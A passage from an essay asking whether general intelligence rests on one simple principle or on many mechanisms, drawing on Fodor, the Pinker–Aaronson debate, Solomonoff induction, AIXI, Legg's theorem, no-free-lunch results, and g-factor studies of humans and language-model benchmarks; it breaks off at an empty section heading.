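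When someone is forming a belief, by contrast, anything they know may turn out to bear on the question. Fodor called this property isotropy. Suppose a man comes home and finds his milk sour. He blames the shop until he notices the oven clock flashing and remembers a neighbour complaining that the lift had stopped. He concludes that there has been a power cut. Nothing about milk suggests that lifts are relevant, but he was able to use the fact. Fodor added that the merit of a belief depends on the person's whole system of beliefs, for instance on whether the belief makes that system simpler.

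Fodor thought the mind was a kind of computer, which is why belief formation worried him. If any fact may be relevant to a belief, a program would take far too long to check them all, and to check only some it must first pick the right ones, which is most of the problem. He concluded that the more widely a mental process draws on the rest of the mind, the less anyone understands it. Half in jest, he called this his First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science.

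In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used a related argument against the theory that the mind is made entirely of modules. A module for catching cheats should run when people exchange favours but not when they admire a view. Something must therefore distinguish exchanges from other situations, which requires handling a wider range of situations than the module does. If a general mechanism does this, the mind is not made entirely of modules, and if another module does it, we still have to explain what selects that module's inputs.

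One solution is to have no dispatcher. The psychologist H. Clark Barrett suggested in 2005 that modules could work like enzymes, which float among many molecules and act only on those that fit. Every module would have access to every input, and most would do nothing. But two modules will sometimes respond at the same time and prompt opposite actions. Minsky had seen this difficulty in *Hierarchies*, where he lists "How will conflicts be settled?" among the questions for anyone designing a society of agents.

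A theory of many mechanisms therefore has more difficulty explaining how abilities work together than explaining the abilities themselves. One module could read the walker's map perfectly and another could keep perfect track of her promises, but if nothing connected the two, she might still walk on along the ridge. A single learner that handled both could relate them as it relates anything else. Each additional closed mechanism gives the theory more connections to explain, and its defenders have explained much less about these connections than about particular skills.

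LLMs suggest that Fodor was partly too pessimistic. In a typical LLM, each new word can draw on any earlier word in the context window, so a remark about a lift can affect a conclusion about milk many pages later. Ordinary computation can evidently find relevant facts in a large body of text. A weaker form of Fodor's law still holds, because nobody can yet explain in general terms how a trained network picks out what is relevant.

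### Pinker and Aaronson

One of Fodor's targets in 2000 was the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *How the Mind Works* presents the mind as a system of evolved mechanisms. In June 2022 Pinker applied a similar view to AI in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, whether a basketball strategy is clever depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays by professional or college rules. He infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so engineers should expect "better and better gadgets" and no "wonder algorithm".

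Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence, but offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Most people would call it superintelligent. If the mind is a computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron.

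Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and world government. He also argued that a thousandfold increase in speed hardly helps, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity and science has to wait for experiments. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, as well as the extra speed.

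They continued the debate a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and great strength, he argued, but no single physiology produces them all. Aaronson replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a machine that plays music, sends letters, keeps a calendar and does difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably doubt that one device would do such different things, but a computer does them all.

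Aaronson's reply exposes a gap in Pinker's argument. Intelligence can be relative to goals without each goal needing its own mechanism, just as a satellite navigator can use the same algorithm for every destination. But the Einstein example doesn't support the idea that intelligence is simple either, since a faithful simulation would copy every mechanism in his brain, however many there were. Aaronson and Pinker were mainly arguing about whether superintelligence is a sensible idea, and Aaronson could be right about that even if Minsky was right about how minds work.

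Aaronson's view of the engineering has since held up better than Pinker's. Pinker observed in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except as a demonstration. People now use its successors for all three. Aaronson had said to watch for original mathematical proofs by the end of the decade, and LLMs have produced them. The gadgets are much less separate than Pinker expected, although one trained network could still contain many mechanisms.

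Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since defended a more cautious version of Pinker's view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and deny that it is "a unified capacity". They argue that ranking minds on a single scale requires an arbitrary choice of how much each task counts. Unlike Pinker, they accept that an AI could have outstanding general intelligence and still make silly mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares's website has a partial answer in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* If one sister composes better and the other writes better novels, neither is clearly smarter, but the comparison is easier if one is better at two thousand things. This dispute is about how to measure intelligence. Even a mind with a single mechanism could have uneven skills if it had practised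 some more than others.

### Where the two camps part

The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some method that is not itself a bundle of narrow ones works well across real-world problems. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general mind combines many narrow methods. If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one field should help in many others, whereas in an ensemble each field mostly has to be learned separately. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because an ensemble still needs a way to choose, create and coordinate its narrow methods, and a procedure that could do this for any problem would itself be quite general.

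Both camps accept that some structure is built in. Goyal and Bengio, on the side of simplicity, list thirteen biases. They differ from Cosmides and Tooby over how much structure there is and, even more, over whether it is general or specific to particular subjects. The assumption that most things depend on only a few others applies to cars, illnesses and quarrels, while a mechanism for detecting cheats applies only to cheats. A learner with a dozen general assumptions could still count as simple, but hundreds of inborn mechanisms for particular subjects would be very hard to reconcile with a few principles.

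They also disagree about whether integration, the process by which separate abilities share information and guide one course of action, is a single mechanism. Silver and Sutton's single goal of reward would give every ability a common purpose, while Minsky relied on K-lines, critics, censors and chains of command. This question matters more than the number of abilities, because a single mechanism that joined them all would be at least one powerful principle to find, even if the abilities themselves were a jumble. Damage to that mechanism should disrupt many combinations of abilities at once but leave the separate abilities intact. If many mechanisms join the abilities, combinations should tend to fail one at a time.

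The last disagreement is about what counts as "few". One could claim that the whole cortex runs one algorithm but that its settings vary by area, such as how fast each area learns and which others it connects to. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper gives 52 distinct areas in each hemisphere. At twenty settings per area and ten bits per setting, the full list takes about 10,000 bits and fits on a page. At ten thousand settings per area, it would be as long as a novel, and calling the design simple would be misleading.

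The number of settings matters, and so does how precise they have to be. If most values work about equally well, the algorithm produces the intelligence and the settings only fine-tune it. If small changes to almost any setting destroy general intelligence, then the settings contain much of the design, and the theory of many mechanisms is essentially right.

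## How simple a general predictor can be: the mathematical results

Nobody knows how many settings a brain needs or how precise they have to be. Mathematicians have asked the easier question of how short the description of a completely general learner could be. They mostly study learners that predict the next symbol in a sequence. Many other problems can be put in this form, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. To diagnose a patient, for example, a doctor could write out the symptoms and illness of each earlier patient in turn, add the new patient's symptoms, and predict what comes next.

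### Solomonoff induction

The most general method known comes from Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). It starts with every possible computer program and discards those whose output does not match the sequence so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of two to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The programs then vote on the next symbol in proportion to their weights. In symbols, the total weight behind a sequence x is

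M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has 2^6, or 64, times the weight of the longer, so the method gives the next symbol a 64 in 65 chance of being 0. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and the next prediction depends only on the longer one.

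The method learns quickly. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty after every symbol: zero if it gave the right symbol a probability of 1, one bit if it gave it a half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. If some 300-bit program generates the sequence, that program never drops out, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−300). The penalties add up to at most log₂(1/M(x)), so they never exceed 300 bits, however long the sequence. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so the method makes at most 300 wrong guesses. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a general version of this proof that also covers sequences with some randomness.

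Nobody can run the method, however, because the list of programs is infinite and some of them run forever without printing another symbol. No general procedure can identify these programs, a fact known as the halting problem. A computer can improve its estimates by running the programs for longer, but it can never calculate how far its current prediction is from the one the method defines.

### AIXI

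Solomonoff's method only predicts. Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to get an agent called AIXI, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a is an action, o an observation and r a reward. The present step is k, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

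- The final sum is Solomonoff's weighting again. Each q is a program that might be running the world, and the sum includes those that would answer the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards.
- The square bracket adds up all the rewards from now until the end.
- The alternating Σ and max signs look ahead, much as a chess player does. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action.
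- The argmax picks the action that has the highest average total reward.

Suppose AIXI plays noughts and crosses without knowing the rules, and gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. At first, many different programs fit what it has seen. After some games, most of the weight is on short programs that contain the real rules and the opponent's habits, and AIXI finds good moves by using those programs to look ahead.

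AIXI achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. Hutter thinks human intelligence is probably messy but sees no reason why ideal intelligence should be. He expects reasoning, creativity and most other abilities to emerge from AIXI's formula, much as an endlessly detailed fractal can emerge from a one-line formula. He admits that most of these claims still lack proofs.

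AIXI also combines abilities in a very simple way. It bases each decision on its whole history and tries to maximize a single total of future reward, so information from a map and from a promise would enter the same calculation without any special link between them. This may not amount to a self. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having a model of itself. It can't have an exact one, because the possible worlds it considers are all computer programs, and no computer program can do what AIXI does.

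Simplified versions of AIXI do run, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a small version of poker by trial and error. He wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of old arcade games this way. By 2015 DeepMind's DQN had learned 49 of them, but it was a neural network that used little of AIXI's formula.

### Why no short predictor can learn everything

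Solomonoff's method is short but impossible to run. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable method is both short and nearly as general.

His assumptions are generous. A predictor is any program that reads a string of zeros and ones and always answers with a guess at the next symbol. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how many it made before. The proof has four steps:

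1. Take any predictor. Get its first guess and write down the opposite symbol. Feed it that symbol, get its next guess, write down the opposite again, and continue for ever. The predictor is wrong about every symbol of the resulting sequence.
2. A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for running it and reversing its guesses. The description length of the sequence is therefore at most that of the predictor plus a small constant, c.
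3. Now suppose the predictor can learn every sequence with a description length of n bits or less. It can't learn the opposite sequence, so the opposite sequence must be longer than n bits to describe.
4. The predictor's own description length must therefore be greater than n − c.

For example, take a predictor that first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last symbol will repeat. Its opposite sequence is 101010…, a simple alternating sequence. A better predictor that recognises alternation will have a different opposite sequence, only slightly harder to describe than the predictor. Guessing at random some of the time doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

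As Sterkenburg recounts, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of construction in 1963 to argue that no computable method can find every computable pattern. The construction also gives another proof that Solomonoff's method is not computable, since a computable version would have an opposite sequence that it could never learn.

Legg also shows that the lower limit is nearly exact. For every n there is a predictor that learns all the sequences up to n bits and has a description length of at most

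n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c

with a different constant c. For n = 1,000 this is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. The difficulty is that some programs stop printing, and it can't wait for all of them. Legg solves this by building in one number, h, which is how many of the programs go on printing for ever. The predictor waits until h programs have printed enough symbols, and once the sequence is long enough these can only be the right ones.

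Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in the number h. The rest is a short, fixed procedure, and nothing in it resembles Minsky's society of agents or a set of evolved modules. Legg's theorem therefore gives little support to the view that intelligence consists of many mechanisms. The theorem shows that a predictor this powerful must contain a lot of information, but that information may be a single number that no general procedure could calculate.

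There is also a limit to how powerful anyone could prove such a predictor to be. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, and then print that predictor. If n is a million, the search program is still short, because apart from fixed instructions it only has to contain the number n, which takes about 20 bits. But the predictor must have a description length of about a million bits, and a short program can't print something that has no short description. So no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable systems of axioms the limit is around n = 1,000. Someone might still build a more powerful predictor, but could not prove within those axioms that it had that power.

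Since an agent that seeks rewards has to predict them, Legg concludes that very powerful agents must also be complex. This is true in his sense of "powerful", which means able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity. But simple predictors can learn many sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion random symbols and continues with zeros forever.

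### A short predictor for a world with time limits

The sequences that cause trouble take an enormous amount of calculation to produce. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose symbols each appear within a time limit. After seeing n symbols, it runs each program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It picks the first one, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols seen so far, and predicts that program's next symbol.

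This program eventually learns any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to calculate. By the 300th symbol the limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than all the computers on Earth could perform, so it excludes nothing that anyone could generate in practice. The predictor has an opposite sequence too, but producing it means running the predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows, so that sequence is not one the predictor has to learn.

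Copying the first program that still fits can lead to many mistakes, because each mistake may eliminate only one program. Following the majority of the programs that still fit is better, because each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, prove that this method makes at most log₂ N mistakes when one of the N programs is correct.

Suppose a program of at most 20 bits generates the sequence, taking at most a million steps per symbol. There are 2^21 − 1, or 2,097,151, programs of up to 20 bits, counting the empty one. Twenty mistakes are enough to narrow these to a single program, so the predictor makes at most 20. Running each one for a million steps takes about two trillion steps in total, so a processor that performs three billion steps a second could make each prediction in about twelve minutes.

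If the programs can instead be up to 300 bits long, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, the predictor makes at most 300 mistakes but has about 4 × 10^90 candidates to run. A machine that could test a billion billion programs every second would need about 10^65 years for one prediction. The only change in the predictor's code is that the number 20 has become 300. So a predictor can follow a short, general and computable principle and learn from very few mistakes, yet take far too long to be useful.

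*The No-Free-Lunch Theorem* (2026), a set of notes for the course Topics in Learning Theory, applies the same formula to all Python programs of 100 lines. A majority vote among them would make at most about 56,000 mistakes, which is few for a method that could learn anything such a program can describe. But the halting problem makes the vote impossible to run without a time limit on the programs. Even with a limit, the vote would be far too slow, because the number of candidate programs would have more than 16,000 digits. Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on time and program length is also computable but far too slow to use.

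### No free lunch

A practical learner can't try every candidate, so it must favour some over others. The no-free-lunch theorem seems to show that no such preference is better than any other. In the version in Lattimore and Hutter's (2011) *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, a learner sees the correct labels for some cases and has to guess the rest. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average, no better than chance.

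The proof works by counting. Four days that can each be wet or dry have sixteen possible records. If the first three days were dry, only two records remain, one with a dry fourth day and one with a wet one. If all sixteen records were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so three dry days are no evidence about the fourth. The same argument applies to longer records, such as one that begins with three thousand dry days.

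People often cite the theorem as proof that each subject needs its own specially designed algorithm. If that were right, it would be a mathematical argument for a mind made of specialised mechanisms, and a simpler one than Cosmides and Tooby's evolutionary argument.

Lattimore and Hutter reply that problems are not all equally likely. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, nobody thinks it has an even chance of being green tomorrow. They replace the equal probabilities with Solomonoff's weights, which give more probability to problems with some structure, and prove that a learner can then beat chance. They call this result "extremely weak", and the learner's advantage could indeed be tiny. The proof depends mainly on one very simple rule, that every case has the same label. This rule keeps a fixed share of the total probability however many cases there are, so a learner gains something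 by guessing it whenever all the known labels agree.

Measurements of real data are better evidence. At most one random string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets from many fields compress far more than random strings do. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks provably generalised well, although the tables had none of the spatial layout that such networks are designed to use. GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random weights showed some of this bias.

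These results suggest that one general bias towards simplicity is useful in many fields, contrary to the argument for specially designed algorithms. They probably make the world look more orderly than it is, because researchers mostly collect and share data in which they expect to find a pattern. We also expect structure in the future because we found it in the past, and David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that it is circular, but observe that every scientist relies on it.

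### Whether Solomonoff found the principle

Sterkenburg doubts that the mathematics establishes a preference for short programs as the simple principle behind intelligence. Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to predict correctly in the end because it gives every computable pattern some weight above zero, and other weights above zero would also work. Infinitely many weights must add up to no more than one, so most of them have to be small, but this doesn't determine which programs should get the large ones.

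The choice of programming language also matters, as it does for any description length. Sterkenburg points out that for any working predictor, one can choose a language and a time limit under which it approximates Solomonoff's method. We therefore learn almost nothing about a brain or an LLM by saying that it approximates Solomonoff induction. It is more useful to ask which biases it has and which situations they suit.

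A predictor that is close to the ideal one on average may still fail where general intelligence matters most. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study such predictors, partly to understand why LLMs are so broadly capable. The extra error is small when averaged over all environments by weight, but it can be large in an environment with a very low weight. A predictor could therefore be excellent at ordinary tasks and poor at very unusual ones, with little effect on its average score.

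Sterkenburg's objections count against the idea that mathematicians have already found the principle of intelligence, but they don't rule out a short principle that works well in the world as it is. Legg's theorem doesn't rule this out either, because general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require learning every sequence of a given complexity. If a computer could simulate the walker in the hills, it could also generate a sequence of symbols that she would always guess wrongly, but she could still read maps and keep promises.

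A learner needs a way to find good candidates without testing them all. To make the 300-bit search as fast as the 20-bit one, it would have to cut the number of candidates by a factor of 2^280, or about 2 × 10^84. A hint that rules out all but one candidate in 1,024 saves ten bits, so 28 independent hints of that kind would be enough, provided they never ruled out the right program. One 280-bit hint would also be enough, as would 280 independent one-bit hints. The mathematics therefore allows both the dozen or so hints that Goyal and Bengio expect, which apply to almost everything, and the large number that Minsky expected, which each apply to only a few situations.

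## Whether one factor behind test scores means one mechanism

If the mathematics allows both a dozen broad hints and hundreds of narrow ones, only evidence about real minds can decide between them. The oldest such evidence is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman tested 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. At a village school in Berkshire, he measured the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each of the 24 oldest children could reliably detect. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he compared such results with the boys' examination ranks in subjects like Latin and mathematics. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he concluded that all these abilities share one common element, and he titled one section "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function".

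Later psychologists have confirmed many times that people with better verbal skills tend to have better spatial skills and better memories too. They measure this pattern with correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such connection. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

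### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many scores in one number, first rescales each test's scores to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It then finds the weights, one per test and with squares that add up to one, that make the weighted total vary as much as possible from person to person. That total is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance is its own variance divided by the number of tests.

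With two tests that correlate at 0.5, the best weights are equal, the total has a variance of 1.5, and the share is 1.5/2, or 75%. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

One component therefore takes 55% of the variance in ten tests that correlate at 0.5, and 10% in ten unrelated tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60% as the typical share in people, which is roughly what the formula predicts from the correlations between their test scores. The percentage is mostly the average correlation in another form, so someone who already knows that correlation learns very little from it.

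A statistical factor like this need not be a cause. A cost-of-living index rises when rents and food prices rise together, and it may predict how many families fall into debt, but it doesn't raise any prices. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the component that the calculation produces, from "psychological g", a single capacity that makes people good at all the tests. Psychometric g certainly exists. It predicts results at school and work, and the factors from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, but a good index could do all that as well. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar distinction for AI, between performing well on a wide range of tasks and having some hidden property that explains the performance.

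The general factor also concerns only the differences between people. If Byrnes is right that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, and if that algorithm works equally well in everyone, then people's scores would differ for other reasons and the algorithm would not contribute to the correlations between scores. A simple core of intelligence could therefore exist without a general factor, and the reverse is also possible.

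### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed the reverse with dice. Suppose someone rolls a handful of dice, leaves half of them on the table, and rolls the rest again. Over many repetitions, the first and second totals correlate at 0.5 because they share half their dice.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, made up ten "tests" from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and treated the totals as marks. He then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which checks whether the columns of the correlation table are in proportion. The result was 1.04, and a general factor should give a value near 1. Anyone who didn't know the marks came from dice would have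 taken them as further evidence for Spearman's general factor.

Thomson had arranged those overlaps by hand, but in later versions of the theory he left them to chance. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small processes, and that how strong a person is in one has no connection with how strong they are in another. Each test score is the sum of 500 processes picked at random. Any two tests will have about 250 in common, which is half of each total, so they correlate at about 0.5. In general, if one test uses a proportion p₁ of the processes and another uses p₂, the expected correlation is

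r = √(p₁ × p₂)

In ten such tests, the first component accounts for about 55% of the variance, the same as in people. Only about one process in 1,024 is expected to take part in all ten tests, which on average leaves about one such process. The component roughly measures the total strength of a person's processes. It would help predict their score on an eleventh test, but there is no general mechanism behind it.

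Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that a process which can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only cut Spearman's factor into slices. This is a fair objection to using Thomson to defend a modular mind. If every test used its own closed mechanism and nothing else connected them, the correlations would be zero, though good health or good schooling could still connect them by strengthening many modules at once. To match the correlations found in people, a typical test in Thomson's model has to use nearly half of everything in the mind, far more than a module that only detects cheats. But the slicing matters a great deal to whether intelligence is simple, because a thousand different processes would take much longer to describe than one.

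Tredoux also objects that the steps in a hard problem depend on one another, so something has to divide up the work and combine the results, while the effects of Thomson's processes are only added together. The same difficulty came up with Minsky's agents and with Cosmides and Tooby's mechanisms.

### Mutualism and process overlap

In Thomson's model the correlations come from what the tests share. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities could begin unrelated and become correlated as they grow, because each one helps the others. A child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to follow a maths lesson. They called this mutualism, after species that help each other to thrive, and adapted their equations from ecology. In the model each ability eventually levels off at

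xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ

where xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would have reached without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j contributes to it. The sum runs over all the other abilities.

Suppose there are ten abilities, the K values are unrelated and equally variable, and every M is 0.075. An ability at a level of 100 adds only 7.5 to each of the others. But those gains produce further gains, and the final levels correlate at about 0.5. The first component again accounts for about 55% of the variance, although nothing in the model is common to all ten abilities.

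Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson. It also assumes that each test uses many processes, but some are used much more widely than others. Most tests need executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, while only a few need a process for rotating shapes. A weak executive process can be a bottleneck, limiting a person's score even when her other processes are strong. If she has a 90% chance of rotating the shapes correctly but only a 50% chance of keeping track of the steps, she will solve about 45% of the puzzles that require both. Perfect rotation would raise that only to 50%.

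On this theory, the general factor only summarises the combined effect of the executive processes and is not any single one of them. The theory is something of a compromise between the two camps, with a few widely used processes and many specialised ones. The widely used ones may plausibly also join abilities together, since the walker in the hills had to keep both the map and the promise in mind to weigh one against the other.

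### What could separate the explanations

A single common cause can produce correlations of 0.5 as easily as the other models can, so correlations from one occasion cannot show which model is right. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, credit Thomson with seeing this almost from the start. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went, and did not claim to have refuted it.

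Following people over time is more informative. If mutualism is right, of two teenagers who reason equally well, the one with the larger vocabulary should improve more at reasoning over the next year or so. A fixed common cause gives no reason to expect this. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that vocabulary and reasoning each helped predict growth in the other among 785 people aged 14 to 25. This gives mutualism some support, though a common cause that changes with age and affects vocabulary first might produce a similar pattern.

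Training experiments, however, are some evidence against theories in which abilities readily strengthen one another. People who practise working-memory tasks usually get better at similar tasks and at little else. Mutualism could still be right, because a study lasting a few weeks could easily miss so small an effect. With the numbers above, a ten-point gain in one ability directly adds only three quarters of a point to another.

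Process overlap theory predicts that tests with heavy executive demands will correlate most strongly with all the others. Tests of reasoning and working memory do tend to have high weights on the general factor. But Spearman's defenders can accept this and say that those tests are the best measures of general ability.

The best evidence would come from strengthening or weakening one suspected mechanism without changing the others. If it were the common cause, every test score should change, roughly in proportion to that test's weight on the factor. If it were one of Thomson's processes, only scores on the tests that use it should change. Such experiments are hard on people and much easier on AI models.

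### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have so far mostly repeated Spearman's analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 language models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their twelve tests covered subjects from school mathematics to medicine. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for people.

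Some of the difference comes from the tests. All twelve were in text, and none measured spatial ability. Three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. Models also don't get tired or lose concentration, which makes their scores more consistent. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but the data didn't fit that structure. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have been taught.

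Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all of five main tests, and the first component took 90% of their variance. He also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four tests:

| Release period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
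| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all relied on bigger networks and more data, so every ability improved together, but later began to specialise.

The groups are too small to show this. With so few models, even unrelated tests look related. If the scores on the four tests were random, the first component would still explain over 70% of the variance on average for three models, and about 60% for four. The 79% and the 64% are close to these chance levels. The two middle figures are clearly above chance, but the fall from 92% to 80% depends on fifteen models. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component's share on the four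 tests stayed above 90%.

He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from the five test scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing the first component makes such a result almost inevitable. If five tests all correlate equally, however strongly, removing it leaves every pair correlated at exactly −0.25. More interestingly, the remainders formed two groups, with competition mathematics and advanced science in one, and school arithmetic and coding in the other.

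### Later models are better at everything

A more general problem for all these studies is that abilities can correlate simply because they improve over the same period. Among children aged five to fifteen, spelling correlates with running speed, because older children are better at both. Newer AI models likewise tend to do better on most tests, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each of his five tests, the share fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations were still positive, so improvement over time explains only part of the factor.

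Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed scores on 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that partly tracked the number of adjustable weights in each model. Removing the effect of size cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as in humans. A standard test for the number of factors also suggested five, whereas most other studies have found one.

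The largest recent analysis of leading models, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), covers 421 configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance. In a second calculation, which counts only the variance that tests share, the first factor's portion fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date. Even with 96 configurations, the size of that fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor with 75% of the variance in 156 models, so the general factor still appears in larger samples despite Krakauer's "fall of G".

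Zhu then predicted each model's score on a test from its scores on the others. For four tests based on paid work, such as office tasks and customer service, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was small, and it reversed with another family of prediction methods, but it suggests that models have some strengths that a single number does not capture.

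Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half the variance in scores. A much weaker second component separated out models that were good at computer-based tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, nearly all of them versions of Claude. Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and the benefit had apparently not yet spread to advanced mathematics.

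In AI models, the general factor partly reflects size and release date, neither of which is a principle of intelligence. A larger network might score higher on all kinds of tests because it applies one powerful method better, or because it has room for more separate tricks. This kind of analysis mostly can't reveal the principles that LLMs share, for the same reason that it couldn't reveal a uniform cortex. Nearly all LLMs use the same basic network design and first learn to predict text, so those features can't explain why one model scores higher than another.

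Developers could learn more by experiment. They could give several copies of one model the same amount of extra training, each in a different subject, and then test every copy in every subject. If training in chemistry raised scores in law and chess almost as much as in chemistry, that would be good evidence for the deep explanation. If each copy improved only in its own subject, the general factor would mostly reflect how widely companies spread their effort.

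## What brains and AI training programs suggest about built-in structure

A simple core of intelligence would be common to all human brains, so differences between people's test scores reveal little about it. Byrnes treats the human brain as proof that such a core exists, but the size of the genome sets only a loose upper limit on how complicated the brain's design can be, and how loose depends on how much information a genome can hold.

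### What fits in a genome

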